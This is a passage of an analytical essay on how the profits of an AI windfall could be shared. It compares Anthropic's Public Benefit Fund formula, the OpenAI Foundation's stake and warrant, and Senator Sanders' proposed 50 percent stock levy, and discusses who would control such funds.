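(1 − *s*) × (1 − 99/*Y*)

of world income *Y*. As *Y* grows, this approaches 1 − *s*. A 5 percent public stake lets the private owners approach 95 percent of world income, and a 50 percent stake lets them approach 50 percent. To hold them to 10 percent in the running example, the public would have to own about 89 percent of the company.

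A small stake can still pay for a generous income floor. In the running example, 5 percent of the developer's profit would give every person on Earth about $4,600 a year, and in the larger case about $50,000. A stake of this size reduces poverty more as the world gets richer, but it does very little to reduce concentration.

A public stake also captures only the money that reaches shareholders. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion. Some of its suppliers are also investors, and if they charge more for computing, they gain at the expense of the other shareholders, including any public fund.

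An owner's stake also shrinks when the company issues new shares to other investors. If an owner with 26 percent of a company buys nothing in two funding rounds, and the new shares sold in each round make up a tenth of the enlarged company, the stake falls to about 21 percent. It does not necessarily lose value, since the company now has the investors' money, but it brings a smaller fraction of any later windfall.

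### Anthropic's rising stake

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *Investing in the public benefit* that it would commit 5 percent of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approved. Its board could choose to add another 2 percent "for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline".

That phrase can be read in two ways. If the increases compound, the company must reach 1.5 times the baseline for the first addition, 2.25 times for the second and about 3.4 times for the third. If each increase is half of the original baseline, the thresholds are 1.5, 2 and 2.5 times. The table shows the fund's stake under each reading if the board approves every addition.

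| Company's value (multiple of baseline) | Stake if increases compound | Stake if each increase is half the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7% | 7% |
| 5 | 11% | 21% |
| 10 | 15% | 41% |
| 25 | 19% | 101% |
| 100 | 27% | impossible |

The right-hand reading fails at 25 times the baseline, where the fund would own more than the whole company. The other owners' combined holdings would already have peaked when the company was worth about 12 times the baseline. After that, each addition to the fund's stake would cost them more than the growth had brought, which would violate the incentive alignment that O'Keefe and colleagues wanted. With compounding, growth from one threshold to the next leaves the other owners richer until they hold only about 6 percent of the company.

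Reports on the prospectus, the document in which Anthropic described itself to investors before its initial public offering (IPO), also support the compounding reading. Mint says the extra 2 percent becomes available with each "successive" 50 percent rise in the share price. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, gives the baseline as the IPO price of $83 a share and the first threshold as about $124.50. These figures don't settle the question, because the first threshold is the same under both readings. The second would be about $187 with compounding and $166 without.

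The announcement refers to the company's value, but Mint refers to its share price. If Anthropic raised a huge sum by selling new shares at $83, its value would rise but its share price would not, so a trigger based on the share price is harder to reach.

Mint reports that Anthropic issued 846,840,960 shares to its public benefit subsidiary, slightly under 5 percent of the total. This suggests that stockholders approved the move, although KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story from after the November offering, still describes the 5 percent as a plan. At $83 each, the shares are worth about $70 billion.

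If Anthropic became the developer in the running example and investors valued it at twenty times its yearly profit, it would be worth nearly 10,000 times the $1.5 trillion at which it went public. That would be enough for 22 compounding additions to the fund's stake. The fund would own 49 percent of the company, and the other owners would keep 46 percent of world income. In the larger case, the fund would own 61 percent and the others would keep 39 percent. These figures are based on the company's total value, and a trigger based on share price would give slightly smaller stakes.

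A formula that lowers the private owners' share as the world gets richer is unusual, and it would be a real limit if it were binding. But the board may decline every addition, in which case the fund would stay at 5 percent and the other owners would keep 94 percent of world income in the larger case. Each addition would also require directors to make their own investors immediately poorer. Going from 49 to 51 percent, for example, would cut the other owners' holdings by about 4 percent.

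### The OpenAI Foundation's stake and warrant

The OpenAI Foundation holds 26 percent of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion when the company restructured in 2025, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*. The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to obtain more shares on stated terms. It pays out if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, an average of about 16.6 percent a year.

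OpenAI did not give the number of shares when it announced the warrant, so outsiders could not calculate the Foundation's part of a windfall. If the warrant were for one new share for every ten existing ones, the Foundation's stake would rise from 26 to about 33 percent, and the most the other owners could keep would fall from 74 to 67 percent of world income.

Unlike Anthropic's, this formula has a single step, so a company that grew ten-thousandfold would give the Foundation the same fraction as one that grew elevenfold. The step is also the kind of sudden jump that O'Keefe and colleagues ruled out. With one new share for every ten, the other owners' stakes would shrink by 9 percent when the price crossed the threshold. They might prefer to keep the price just below it until the 15 years had passed.

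### A levy of half the stock

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much larger stake in June 2026. According to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI*, his bill would make leading AI companies with at least $200 million in yearly revenue pay a one-time tax of 50 percent of their stock. The shares would go into a sovereign wealth fund (a government-owned investment fund), which Sanders expected to be worth about $7 trillion and to pay Americans a dividend of 5 percent a year. That is $350 billion a year, or a little over $1,000 a person. The New Republic thought the bill would struggle to pass, and it has not become law.

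The table compares the private owners' share of world income under different stakes, assuming that the developer pays out all its profit and the public holder passes its part on to people outside the company.

| Public stake | Running example | Larger case |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fund, no additions | 85.6% | 94.1% |
| OpenAI Foundation, without the warrant | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| Sanders bill | 45.1% | 49.5% |
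| Anthropic's fund, every compounding addition | 46.0% | 38.6% |

The Sanders figures almost match the Nash solution's when income is the measure, because both divide the developer's gains in half. The windfall function leaves private owners with slightly more, at 48.2 and 52.7 percent. It also takes under 1 percent of the profit of a firm that earns 1 percent of gross world product, whereas the levy takes half at any level.

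Sanders justified the levy by arguing that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity". Gabriel and Kasirzadeh make a similar argument from the tree of knowledge, but they conclude that everyone has a claim. Americans are about 4 percent of humanity. In the running example, their half of the profit would come to more than $1 million a year each, while the average income elsewhere might still be around $10,000. The levy would limit what the company's owners keep, but it would concentrate much of the profit in one country.

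The public's half of the stock could also shrink. If the companies pay out all their profit and investors value them at twenty times that profit, dividends cover the 5 percent payment exactly. If they reinvest half their profit, the fund would have to sell 2.5 percent of its shares each year to cover the rest, and after 20 years its stake would have fallen from 50 to 30 percent of the stock.

The bill would make companies separate their AI business from the rest, which gives them a reason to put valuable assets in the untaxed part. The $200 million revenue threshold also matters because AI companies grow so fast. Anthropic had $41 million in revenue in 2023, so a levy that applied the threshold only once could miss the company that later produced the windfall.

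### Who decides how to spend it

Anthropic's fund is a wholly owned limited liability company. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, told The New Indian Express that this structure keeps decisions with the company and makes transparency voluntary. Anthropic has promised to report on the fund's activities and has ruled out using its shares for lobbying or political giving. But shares in a wholly owned subsidiary still belong indirectly to the parent company's shareholders, who give up nothing until the fund gives something away. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told Boston 25 News that the announcement was "more of an intention to do things in the future" than an act.

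The LLC's advantage is flexibility, which Mittendorf said would let it make payments to individuals that a charity could not. This overstates the difference, since GiveDirectly, a nonprofit that KSL describes, already sends cash to poor households. The LLC's flexibility matters more for paying people who are not poor, such as an accountant with savings who loses her job to AI. Wolfolds thought that identifying the people AI had affected might be harder than paying them.

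Whoever controls Anthropic controls the fund. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company generally elects and removes a majority of its board. On most other shareholder matters, the seven founders together have 50.1 percent of the votes through one special share, which carries no right to profits. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* notes that outside investors don't have the final say on the board majority or these other matters.

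The founders have also pledged to give away 80 percent of their stock, a promise that Mint calls non-binding. Each can sell or give away up to 98 percent of the stock held at the IPO before losing a vote in the special share, so they could keep the promise and have as much control as before. Donating stock reduces the founders' share of world income but not necessarily their power, and limiting that power was the main reason for capping wealth in a very rich world.

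The OpenAI Foundation holds shares in OpenAI and also controls the company. It can appoint OpenAI's board, as Olson (2026) points out in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*. It has a legal duty to pursue a public purpose, but most of its wealth comes from OpenAI's stock, so its directors have a financial reason to favor whatever raises the share price.

American law requires private foundations, but not public charities, to pay out about 5 percent of their assets each year. On a stake of $130 billion, that would be $6.5 billion. The OpenAI Foundation committed $1 billion earlier in 2026, which is less than 1 percent of the stake. But if a foundation sold 5 percent of its shares every year to pay for urgent needs, its 26 percent of the company would fall to 12 percent after 15 years, and more of any later windfall would go to the buyers of those shares instead of the public.

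The Sanders bill would give control to seven commissioners nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. They could use the commission's voting shares to block AI decisions they thought bad for the country. Voters could at least replace the politicians who choose the commissioners, but they have no such control over Anthropic's trustees or the Foundation's directors. The commission's votes might be worth less than they seem, because half of Anthropic's ordinary shares would carry only about a quarter of the votes on most matters, so the law would also have to override the founders' special share.

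A government that owns half of an industry has mixed motives in regulating it. The New Republic worried that taxpayers would profit from data centers they dislike and from the loss of their own jobs. But public ownership could help keep prices down for Americans. If a company raises its price by a dollar, its American customers pay the whole dollar and get back at most 50 cents through the fund, so a commission that served them would want lower prices than a private monopolist would. Foreign customers would have no such protection, because the commission would gain from every extra dollar they paid.

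Elon Musk recommended that Anthropic skip the fund and give its shares directly to the public. That would take the decision away from the company, the trustees and the politicians. Dividing the fund's present shares among eight billion people would give each person about a tenth of a share, worth $9. Many would reasonably sell, mostly to people who already had savings. A fund that may not sell its shares prevents this, but somebody has to run it.

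### Whether giving strengthens the chief executive

When a company pledges money to the public, the money comes from all its shareholders, not only from the person who makes the pledge. Suppose a chief executive owns 2 percent of the developer in the running example. Without a pledge, she receives 18 units, and the other investors decide separately how to spend the remaining 883. Now suppose the company puts 49 percent of its shares into a fund whose spending she directs. Her own income falls to 9 units, but she decides how another 441 are spent. The pledge has moved control over nearly half the profit from many investors to one executive.

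A chief executive who expects to direct the donations may find winning the race more attractive with a windfall clause than without one, particularly if she cares more about shaping the world than about her own consumption. This could undo the safety benefit that Bova and colleagues attribute to windfall clauses, because firms in their model take more care when they gain less from winning.

The best reply to this objection is to have the firm pay a separate distributor, as O'Keefe and colleagues propose. An agreement could stop the firm's executives from choosing the distributor's directors. The objection therefore applies much more to a company-owned fund than to windfall clauses in general. At Anthropic, the trust's power over the board is a partial safeguard, since the chief executive cannot spend the fund's money over the objections of a majority of directors. That safeguard depends on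 the trustees' willingness to oppose the people who run the company.

Another reply is that executives already control most of a successful company's money. Shareholders can rarely force a board to pay dividends, and a chief executive who reinvests 600 units in new AI decides how to use them with or without a pledge. This is true, but reinvested money has to earn a return that satisfies investors. The person who directs donated money answers to fewer people because it doesn't have to earn that return.

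Investors can also avoid the arrangement by not buying shares. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told Boston 25 News that the timing of Anthropic's announcement let investors "know what they're buying". Their consent answers objections made on shareholders' behalf, but not those of people outside the company, who might reasonably prefer a thousand rich investors spending the money separately to one person spending it all.

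Letting many donors choose would reduce the problem. Anthropic expects to dedicate roughly a fifth of its shares to the public good, and the fund accounts for only a quarter of that. The rest consists of the founders' pledges, employees' donations and the company's matching gifts. The company gives three shares for each share donated by longer-serving employees and one for each share donated by newer ones. Olson reports that about half the employees take part, and they choose the causes themselves. The donors may still favor similar causes, because many founders and employees have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most measurable good with each donation. Wolfolds warned that nonprofits tend to pursue work that attracts funding, so causes outside such a movement may suffer.

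### Ownership before the windfall

Growiec and colleagues surveyed policies for redistributing income under transformative AI and found that those aimed at capital ownership matter most under full automation. If wages make up 60 percent of income today and 5 percent once machines do nearly all the work, with the rest going to capital, a training program that raised all wages by a tenth would add 6 percent of total income today but only 0.5 percent later. A public stake of a tenth in all capital would yield 4 percent of total income today and 9.5 percent later. Education, minimum wages and union bargaining all work through wages, so they lose force in the same way.

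If hardware owners take nearly all the income of a fully automated economy, as their model predicts, a public half stake in a software company could be worth little. OpenAI's April 2026 proposal for a Public Wealth Fund, which would pay returns directly to people, is better in this respect because the fund would own a stake in AI-driven growth across many companies. If one developer won outright, the public would gain less from broad ownership than from a stake in that developer, but it wouldn't have to guess the winner in advance.

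The Collective Intelligence Project's case for predistribution, which means sharing ownership and opportunity before the income arrives instead of taxing it afterward, adds a reason to act early. People who already own shares keep them without a yearly vote in the legislature, which matters if the richest owners become too powerful to tax. This advantage is limited because a share is a legal claim, and a company strong enough to defy the tax authorities could also defy its small shareholders.

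Public ownership costs money even if the government starts early. One percent of Anthropic cost about $15 billion at its IPO price and would cost $1.5 trillion after a hundredfold rise. But the IPO price already included the value investors placed on the chance of such a rise. A government that bought shares on the market would therefore be betting taxpayers' money, and would lose the bet if the rise never came. The public gets a windfall without taking that risk only if owners donate the shares or the government takes them by law, and current owners will resist either option less while the shares are cheap.

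Opportunity, the other half of predistribution, would help for a shorter time. Wide access to computing, training and cheap AI would help people earn more only while their work still complements the machines. In Jackson and Kanik's model, a fund that held only the monopolist's shares would be nearly empty during those years, because the workers' losses come before the profit. Full automation would reverse the position, leaving people who have skills but no shares dependent on whatever the owners or the government chose to pay them.
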